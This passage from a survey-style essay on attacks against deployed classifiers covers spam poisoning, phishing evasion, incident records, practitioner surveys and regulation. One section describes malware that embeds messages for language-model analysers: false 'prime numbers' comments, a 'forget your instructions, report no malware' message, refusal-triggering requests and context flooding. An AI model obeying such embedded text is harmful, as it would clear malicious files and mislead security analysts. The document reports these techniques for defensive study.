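Attacks on an online service are also much easier to rehearse than attacks on a car. An attacker can try many altered images through a private account and publish only one that works. If each of ten images had an independent 22% chance of working (the lowest rate in the identity test), at least one would work 92% of the time. To rehearse an attack on a car, an attacker has to get the same model and drive it past printed signs.

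Some products were harder to fool because they had another source of information that the attacker hadn't altered. The vision-language models had the text on a news page, web datasets can be checked against published hashes, and cars can compare data from different sensors. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) contrasts Tesla's system, which has 8 to 11 outside cameras and no lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), with Waymo's, which has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. It explains that the benefit of using different sensors depends on when the system combines their data. If the system merges raw data or features early, an error in one sensor can spread to the shared result. If it interprets each sensor's data separately first, it can cross-check the results, though it may lose some of the benefit of analysing the data together.

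Extra sensors do not guarantee protection, since Gupta and Passerone also describe an attack on combined camera and lidar systems that keeps the two kinds of data consistent. Lidar would probably be of limited use against a sticker on a sign, because it mainly measures shape.

Gupta and Passerone rank attacks on a car's camera as easy, since a printed patch may be enough, and say that poisoning generally requires privileged access to the data or model pipeline. The claim about poisoning is reasonable for data a carmaker collects itself, but not for images downloaded from the web or labels from VirusTotal, where an attacker can use the same public channels as everyone else.

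A product's rule for combining evidence can make one kind of error harder to cause and the opposite kind easier. If a car stores every sign it recognises, hiding a real sign from it is harder, but getting it to accept a fake one is easier. VirusTotal users face the same trade-off when they choose how many engines must flag a file before they treat it as malware. With a threshold of ten, Yang and colleagues' altered malware still counted as malware, but harmless programs could be altered to count as malware too. With a threshold of 30, the average altered harmless program would still have been labelled benign, but so would the average altered malware file, which had 29.4 detections.

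## Recorded attacks by real adversaries

Criminals rarely publish their methods, so most evidence about real attacks comes from companies that run classifiers or sell protection. These companies describe attempts but seldom say how many succeeded.

### Spam filters

Many early spam filters were Bayesian. They estimated how strongly each word pointed to spam and combined the estimates into odds. For example, a filter might put the odds that an email is spam at 1,000 to 1 and block anything above even odds. If a spammer adds five words that are each four times as common in ordinary mail as in spam, the odds fall by a factor of $4^5 = 1{,}024$, to slightly below even, and the email gets through.

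At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that an attacker could train a second filter to automatically find "good words" that help spam get past a filter. His attack was a demonstration, but real spammers also padded their mail with such words.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a later variation from Bursztein's work on Google's defences against abuse. When an email contained several copies of the same part, Gmail displayed only the last. A spammer therefore filled an earlier copy with the names of reputable domains, hoping the filter would count them but the recipient would not see them.

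Spammers have also tried to poison Gmail's training data. According to Bursztein, some of the most advanced groups regularly report huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is strong evidence that real adversaries attempt poisoning without a trigger, because it comes from Google, which operates the filter. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the attempts shifted the filter or how many accounts took part.

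The campaigns were a form of label flipping. In the example with a single threshold, 20 spam emails with a typical score of 8, labelled "benign", would raise the threshold to 5.5. An attacker who could invent emails scoring 20 would need only six, but one who files false reports doesn't have to invent any emails.

Some attackers abuse feedback to get legitimate content penalised. In 2017, a group from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down the app stores' rankings. The attack distorted a ranking rather than a classifier, but a filter that learns from complaints is open to the same tactic.

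### Antivirus and phishing detectors

Bursztein reports rapid growth in underground services that malware writers can pay to run a malicious file through many antivirus products, or to repackage it so that the products no longer recognise it. Some offer a warranty. Testing and repackaging a file in this way is a black-box attack by trial and error. The advertisements for these services show that attackers will pay to evade detectors, but not how often the services work.

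Attacks on phishing detectors are documented in more detail. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that a large security company uses. Its deep learning models compare each web page with the real sites of well-known brands and produce a confidence score for whether the page is imitating one. The system treats pages with high scores as phishing and pages with low scores as harmless, and sends those in between to human analysts.

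*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined phishing pages that a commercial detector was uncertain about, roughly 9,000 of them in July 2022 alone. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues found tricks that attackers had known for decades in a small subset of the others.

These pages are a biased sample of evasions because the most successful attacks are the least likely to be among the 9,000. An attacker who optimised a page against the detector would try to push its confidence as low as possible, and the system would then classify the page as harmless without sending it to an analyst.

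A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to fool a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed real phishing pages to 126 people without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most participants easily recognised others. A company with limited time could start by fixing the detector's errors on pages that also fool people.

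### What incident databases contain

Tuovinen and Halunen searched six public databases in November 2023 for attacks on AI systems, as reported in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* To count, an incident had to be real, deliberate and demonstrably harmful, and it had to exploit a weakness in the AI component itself. Only six incidents fully met these criteria.

Three of the six involved evading a classifier:

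- People made small changes to posts so that Facebook's filters would miss disinformation about COVID-19.
- A coordinated group uploaded many versions of a suicide video to get it past TikTok's moderation.
- Criminals hijacked a camera to defeat facial recognition in a Chinese local government's tax system, then issued fraudulent invoices worth $77 million.

Two others involved bots that wrote posts on Twitter. In one, users taught Microsoft's bot Tay to produce hate speech, which is a poisoning attack, but Tay was not a classifier. The sixth was malicious code in a component of PyTorch, a popular machine learning library. That looks like an ordinary software attack, so it arguably doesn't meet the requirement that an attack exploit a weakness in the AI itself.

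Tuovinen and Halunen classed another 27 incidents as partly relevant, but most of those were demonstrations by people with no malicious intent. Eight more had too little detail to judge. The researchers conclude that the problem was small at the time, but they expect that their search missed some incidents. Two of the databases cover cyberattacks in general and have no easy way to pick out those that exploit AI.

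### Malware with messages for language models

Security companies increasingly use language models to help analyse suspicious files, and some malware now contains text meant to mislead these models. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group, Cisco Talos, traces this technique through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026.

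The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top tells AI systems that they don't need to analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers. The script contains no such code, and the comment has no effect when the script runs. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four different actors.

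The best techniques steered the analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, and the figure would be lower for an average technique. It doesn't measure how often the malware fooled products in use. The 84 samples don't show how common the practice is, because Fetterman collected them with a toolkit, described in *Introducing CAIRN* (2026), that actively searches for such text.

Check Point Research found a similar message in a 2025 malware sample that appeared to be a prototype. The message told the model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had detected no malware.

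In a 2026 case, the security company ESET found a script that a Russia-aligned group known as UAC-0099 had used in the early stages of an attack in Ukraine. The script downloaded further malware, and one of its comments contained a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. ESET, which named the technique GuardBreaker, believes the attackers wanted a language model to refuse the request and stop processing the script before it reached the malicious code. ESET calls this an attempt and doesn't identify any product that it fooled.

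ESET also describes a software package whose main file repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill a model's context window so that it would never properly analyse the malicious script that followed.

An attacker can write these messages without access to the model or any calculation, and can paste the same comment into any number of files. By contrast, an attacker has to fit the computed perturbations in earlier sections to the model or a substitute, and they usually mean nothing to a person. A comment can work because a language model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together and may follow an instruction in the file. An ordinary malware classifier doesn't follow instructions, so it treats the comment like any other bytes in the file.

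Both kinds of change can produce an adversarial example, because the malware still works and the model misclassifies it. But no norm measures how well a sentence will mislead a model, so norm-based certificates offer no protection here.

Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect this text because it has to be in plain language. A search for known wording would find the nine copied comments, but an attacker can easily rephrase a message. A defender could use a language model to recognise new versions, though that model would have to process the same hostile text.

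### Whether real attackers compute gradients

None of these records describes an attacker who calculated a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that this is to be expected on economic grounds, because attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and optimising an input against a model is rarely the cheapest. The researchers also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples.

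They also argue that most research assumes a much simpler target than attackers face. In a typical paper, the attacker sends inputs to a single classifier and sees each answer immediately. Facebook's spam defence has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep learning models at the bottom. The final decision combines the results of several layers and may arrive late. A spammer whose post disappears can't easily tell which layer caught it, or which change to the post would have helped.

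In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible, and they could see only its outputs. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing, without using gradients. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. Counting queries therefore doesn't measure all the effort behind an attack, because it leaves out the time people spend on it.

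Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. In 89% of them, the experiments used only neural networks. Only three papers gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote in 2022 that the expensive part of using adversarial examples is building a tool that can produce varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than doing the optimisation. Language models have probably lowered that cost since then.

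Some later work accepts the argument. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) also reports limited evidence of attacks in practice and suggests that other design choices can often reduce the risk without making the model less accurate. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders don't have a deployed model's gradients, and these systems aren't designed to answer their queries. The paper describes simple changes, made without any knowledge of the model, as a more practical threat. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real cases and doesn't add a new search.

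One reply is that investigators would rarely recognise a computed attack. A company may never find an altered file that got past its detector. If it does, the file may look like any other missed detection, and investigators would need the attacker's own tools to learn how it was made. In their presentation of the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

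Attackers can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to Apruzzese and colleagues by suggesting that an attacker could make random changes, test them and keep the best. The underground testing services suggest that malware writers already do something similar. A model that resists only gradient attacks would offer little protection against this method, so the lack of recorded gradient attacks isn't a reason to ignore adversarial examples.

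Attackers may also have easier options for now. Sophos reviewed its customers' security incidents that were tagged as AI activity in the year to June 2026, and confirmed that 34 involved AI. In nearly all of them, attackers had created fake versions of popular AI products to spread malware. This is weak evidence about classifiers, because malware that evaded a detector might never be tagged, but it fits the economic argument. By the same argument, attackers would put more effort into optimisation if simple tricks stopped working.

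The records therefore support the claim that attackers use simple methods and that these are often enough. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's title, because it is unknown whether some attackers also compute gradients.

### Limiting the influence of each account

Operators have published more advice about defences than measurements of them. Against false "not spam" reports, Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. Suppose every report counts half as much as the previous one from that account. However many reports an account sends, their total weight stays below

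$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \cdots = 2.$$

The attacker who needed 20 false reports could previously have sent them all from one account. They now need at least 11 accounts.

An operator can also give less weight to accounts with little history or a record of false reports. If a new account's report counted a tenth as much as an established user's, the attacker would need 200 new accounts, each sending one report. More generally, Bursztein advises checking whether feedback is authentic and combining it with other evidence before penalising anyone.

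The evidence that rate limits matter is indirect. Bursztein says their widespread use is a major reason for the black market in accounts and internet addresses. Attackers wouldn't pay for these if the limits had no effect. But buying them lets attackers get round the limits, so the protection depends on the price of an account. Attackers can also take over real users' computers.

### Checking a retrained model and its data

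Before releasing a retrained classifier, the operator can run it and its predecessor on the same traffic and compare their answers. This comparison shows the combined effect of all the new samples, whereas RONI tests samples one at a time.

An attacker can still poison the filter slowly, so that each new model differs little from the one before. To help catch this, Bursztein also recommends that the operator keep a "golden" dataset of known attacks and normal content, and release a new model only if it classifies them accurately. Because the dataset stays the same, small shifts add up until the model fails the test. Both checks, like RONI, are likely to miss targeted poisoning, and Bursztein reports no results for either.

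Provenance checks record where training data came from and whether it has changed. The published hashes for web images are the best-supported example. Provenance checks wouldn't have helped against the Gmail campaigns, because the spam emails were authentic and came from their apparent sources. The operator had to judge whether to trust the people who labelled them.

### Layers and human review

Gmail combines a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and other methods that Google keeps secret. Bursztein reasons that a spammer must then evade all of them with the same email. Facebook's design follows the same principle. Both accounts are first-hand, but neither shows how many attacks each layer stops.

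Bursztein reports one success for anomaly detection, which looks for unusual behaviour instead of known attacks. When the price of bitcoin soared in 2017, criminals tried to mine it on Google's cloud computers without paying. Mining changed the computers' use of resources so sharply that Google's system detected it, and the company curbed the attacks. This shows the method can catch a new kind of abuse, though the criminals weren't trying to fool a classifier with altered inputs.

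ESET recommends that AI analysis of malware combine several models with other methods, and that a single language model never decide that a file is safe. If each of three independent analyses had a 35% chance of producing the result the attacker wanted, all three would do so only about 4% of the time. The same text may fool similar models, however, so the real benefit could be much smaller. ESET also advises operators to investigate further when a model gives no answer, which would include a refusal caused by GuardBreaker.

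Fetterman recommends building tools that treat text in a file as evidence and never as an instruction. This is the right goal, but ESET points out that current language models cannot reliably separate the two, so operators still need the additional checks.

Operators can also slow down attackers who search by trial and error. Bursztein advises giving them as little information as possible, delaying it, and limiting how often they can test the classifier. The winning team in the phishing contest used only 320 queries, so a limit has to be strict to stop an expert.

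Human review is usually the last layer, and it takes a lot of staff time. The phishing detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages in a month, or about 290 a day. The company's analysts confirmed that the pages in Draganovic and colleagues' study were phishing, and the detector's developers can use such pages to improve it. But analysts see only the pages the system sends them, so they can't catch a phishing page that the detector classifies as harmless with high confidence.

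## Surveys of practitioners and official requirements

Researchers have collected incident records and have also asked the people who build and run classifiers which attacks they have seen, which they fear and how they respond. These studies explain fairly well why companies have few defences.

### What practitioners report

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), the survey mentioned at the start, found that companies feared poisoning most. For the survey, Kumar and others interviewed 28 organisations, including large corporations, small businesses and government bodies, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Boenisch and others later studied 72 practitioners and found that awareness of security and privacy threats was low because companies put functionality first.

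Grosse and others surveyed 139 industrial practitioners in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). Organisations had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. This may be because attacks prompt companies to defend themselves, but companies with more defences may also notice more attacks.

Mink and others (2023) looked for the reasons behind missing defences by interviewing 21 data scientists and data engineers. They found three main obstacles:

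- Employers gave staff little motivation or training to deal with these attacks.
- Practitioners couldn't judge how much risk their own systems faced, so they had no basis for choosing a defence.
- Company structures and goals favoured other work.

More training would help with the first obstacle, but the second is partly due to gaps in the research. A practitioner who wants to know the risk to a spam filter will find many attack success rates but almost no data on how often anyone attempts these attacks.

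The most recent study has the smallest sample. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals who worked in machine learning or security. They recruited through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message on a university's alumni board, selected the 12 from 24 people who replied, and paid them $5 for ten minutes.

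Five of the 12 participants had come across security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects, including devices that could be reverse engineered and models that leaked private data. The five had not necessarily been attacked, and the vulnerabilities did not necessarily involve poisoning or adversarial examples. Only one answer clearly concerned evasion. That participant said that attackers could easily evade the feature extraction step in defensive security tools.

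The eight participants who had worked with neural networks also chose the attack they thought best described the threat. Five picked poisoning with large amounts of malicious data, two picked altered inputs, and one picked reverse engineering the model. This agrees with the 2020 interviews, though eight answers add little evidence.

Kakkad and colleagues conclude that a background in security makes people more concerned about these attacks, while a background in machine learning doesn't. The evidence for this is weak. They ran six statistical tests on the 12 participants, and the two for security gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.035. Neither is below the threshold of about 0.008 that a standard correction for six tests would require. One of the two tests for machine learning gave 0.056, and a sample this small can't rule out a link between that background and concern.

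About two-thirds of the participants thought security measures would affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance. They are right to expect adversarial training to reduce accuracy, but not every defence does. For example, limiting how many reports each account can file needn't make a spam filter less accurate.

For the academic half of the study, the researchers recruited 15 students as "security or CTF enthusiasts" and paid them $50 for an hour. CTF, or capture the flag, is a kind of hacking contest. In one exercise, the students had to poison a bakery chatbot's training data until it misread orders for one cookie as orders for another product. Nearly all the students had taken part in CTF contests, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning from them, while nine had learned about attacks on websites. The students and the professionals answered different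 questions, so the study describes both groups but doesn't measure the difference between them.

### Why self-reports can't measure attacks

Surveys can undercount poisoning attacks even when companies answer truthfully, because a company that never checks its training data for fabricated samples won't find any. Suppose attackers have poisoned the data of 20 companies out of 100, and one company in ten checks well enough to find out. On average, a survey would record two cases instead of 20. Companies that check would also look less secure than those that don't, because only they would report attacks.

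Respondents can also report too many attacks. Kakkad and colleagues cite interviews by Bieringer and others at small companies, where practitioners often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. One respondent might count a stolen password that exposes a training set as an attack on AI, while another might not. A better survey would ask what checks each company runs, how often, and what they found. A report of no poisoning would then count as evidence if the company had working checks.

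### Whether research rewards attacks over defences

Companies might also lack defences because researchers produce too few usable ones. Zhang (2026) argues this in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, based on the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper. The imbalance was greater at security conferences and journals (189 attack papers and 90 defence papers) than at AI ones (332 and 297). In a second set of surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 attack papers to one defence paper.

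These ratios depend heavily on which reviews are in the sample. Before duplicates are removed, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. Leaving out one review of black-box attacks, which cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers, lowers the ratio to 1.10, while leaving out a review of certified robustness raises it to 1.92. The 2.15 figure is also inflated because it is an average of ratios. Two surveys with ratios of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4 would average 2.1, even though they balance each other. In total, the 15 surveys behind the figure include 627 papers on attacks and 374 on defences, a ratio of 1.68. The remaining imbalance is modest, and its size is uncertain.

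Zhang's explanation of the incentives is more convincing than the count. An attack paper needs to break only one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models, datasets and adaptive attacks without losing much accuracy. Even then, a later paper may break it. Academics can demonstrate an attack in a laboratory, but putting a defence into a product takes engineering that universities rarely do. Companies that do this work have little reason to publish it, so some of the apparent shortage of defences may be due to unpublished work.

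There is a good case for the present practice, because researchers have to understand how systems fail before they can protect them, and premature defences can create false confidence. The papers that broke ten detectors of adversarial examples in 2017 and thirteen more defences in 2020 would probably count as attack research under Zhang's definitions, yet developers learned from them which defences to avoid. Attack research can also show that a threat is weaker than people thought, as the tests of stickers on commercial cars did.

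Zhang accepts that new areas may need more attack research but replies that adversarial examples are no longer new. A temporary imbalance should have shrunk as the field matured, but this one widened between 2017 and 2022. Another objection is that the field needs engineers to deploy existing defences more than it needs new papers. Zhang partly agrees and broadens the proposal to include deployment and maintenance, but doesn't recommend any particular change to incentives.

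The two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests. Developers would learn little from another attack on an undefended image classifier, but an independent attack on a promising defence such as TARO would be very useful. Counting papers as "attack" or "defence" doesn't separate these two kinds of attack.

### NIST's guidance

NIST's guidance on attacks and defences is voluntary. NIST published the draft of its new taxonomy, Special Publication 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft uses the term "SI", for super intelligence, where the previous edition used "AI". In the announcement, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks against agentic systems, which can take actions as well as give answers. The draft's listed topics still include poisoning and evasion.

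In the March 2025 edition, which is still the latest final version, NIST lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three defences against evasion that have remained effective. Formal verification includes the exact methods described earlier. Because all three reduce accuracy and require more computation, NIST considers it an open problem to design models that are both accurate and resistant to evasion.

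For indiscriminate poisoning, NIST recommends cleaning the training data and using training methods that tolerate bad samples. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cites a proof by Jagielski and others that some attacks on a subgroup of inputs, such as samples that share certain features, are impossible to defend against. For targeted poisoning, it suggests controlling access to training data, validating the data, and recording where it came from and whether it has changed. It also mentions differential privacy, which noisy-gradient training can provide.

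The 2025 edition doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the application. It also states that it sets no legal standard, so a company can't violate it. Following it doesn't prove that a classifier is secure.

In June 2026, NIST (2026) also announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the proof applies their logic to AI. The proof is an argument against treating a security test before release as final, but operators can't use such a general result to determine how robust a particular classifier is.

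### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further by creating legal duties. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control both attacks covered here, namely attempts to manipulate training data and inputs designed to make the system err. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning.

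These duties fall mainly on providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They cover uses such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit and identifying people remotely by their faces, and they also cover AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Many of the classifiers most exposed to attack fall outside Article 15. Ordinary spam filters aren't on the list of high-risk uses, and the Act's introduction says that components used solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. Cars come under separate vehicle safety rules.

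Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The duties would then start by 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and by 2 August 2028 for products. Providers should check the current text of the Act before relying on these dates.

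European standards matter here because Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. A provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the duties that the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

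ETSI, a third European standards body, has published a voluntary baseline for AI security, first as a technical specification in 2025 and then as the European standard EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. One provision directly addresses poisoning by requiring developers who train on public data to document its source, including the web address and the time of collection. The reasoning is that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and will then need to find out whether they used it. With these records, a developer could deal with the expired domains described earlier by looking up every image downloaded from a domain after it changed hands.

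### What an auditor can check

It is much easier for an auditor to check that a company took a measure than to check that the measure works. The table compares these two checks for the measures discussed so far.

| Measure | What an auditor can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Source records and hashes | Each file has a recorded origin and still matches its hash | Whether the original file was genuine |
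| Limits on each account | The limits exist and work as designed | How many accounts an attacker can buy |
| Human review of samples | Who reviewed the data, and how much of it | Whether reviewers can recognise a fabricated sample |
| Comparison of old and new models | The operator tests every new model before release | Whether targeted poisoning changed an answer outside the test set |
| Attack tests | Robust accuracy against a named attack and budget | Accuracy against a better attack or a larger budget |
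| Certificates | The proof and its calculations | Anything outside the certified budget |

Attack tests are hard to audit. One of AutoAttack's components performed far better in one software library than in another, so an auditor who specified only the name of the attack could pass a weak model. A standard would also have to specify the software version, the settings and the budget. It would have to require an adaptive attack for defences that use randomness and for detectors that run beside the classifier, but two competent testers might design attacks of very different strength.

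Some readings of Article 15 would require more than any method can provide. If "resilient" meant that no small change to an image could cause an error, every known CIFAR-10 classifier would fail, since even the leading one misclassifies about a quarter of the images at the standard perturbation budget. A provider required to prove robustness to poisoning could usually do so only for tiny poisoning budgets and for some inputs.

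The word "appropriate" lets regulators avoid these readings, but it leaves providers to balance duties that can conflict. Article 15 requires both accuracy and robustness, and adversarial training usually improves robustness but reduces accuracy. A hospital's image classifier that faces few attackers might serve patients better with ordinary training and strict control over who can submit images. To justify that choice, the provider would have to document who could attack the system, through which channels and with what resources. Mink and others' interviewees said they couldn't make that assessment.
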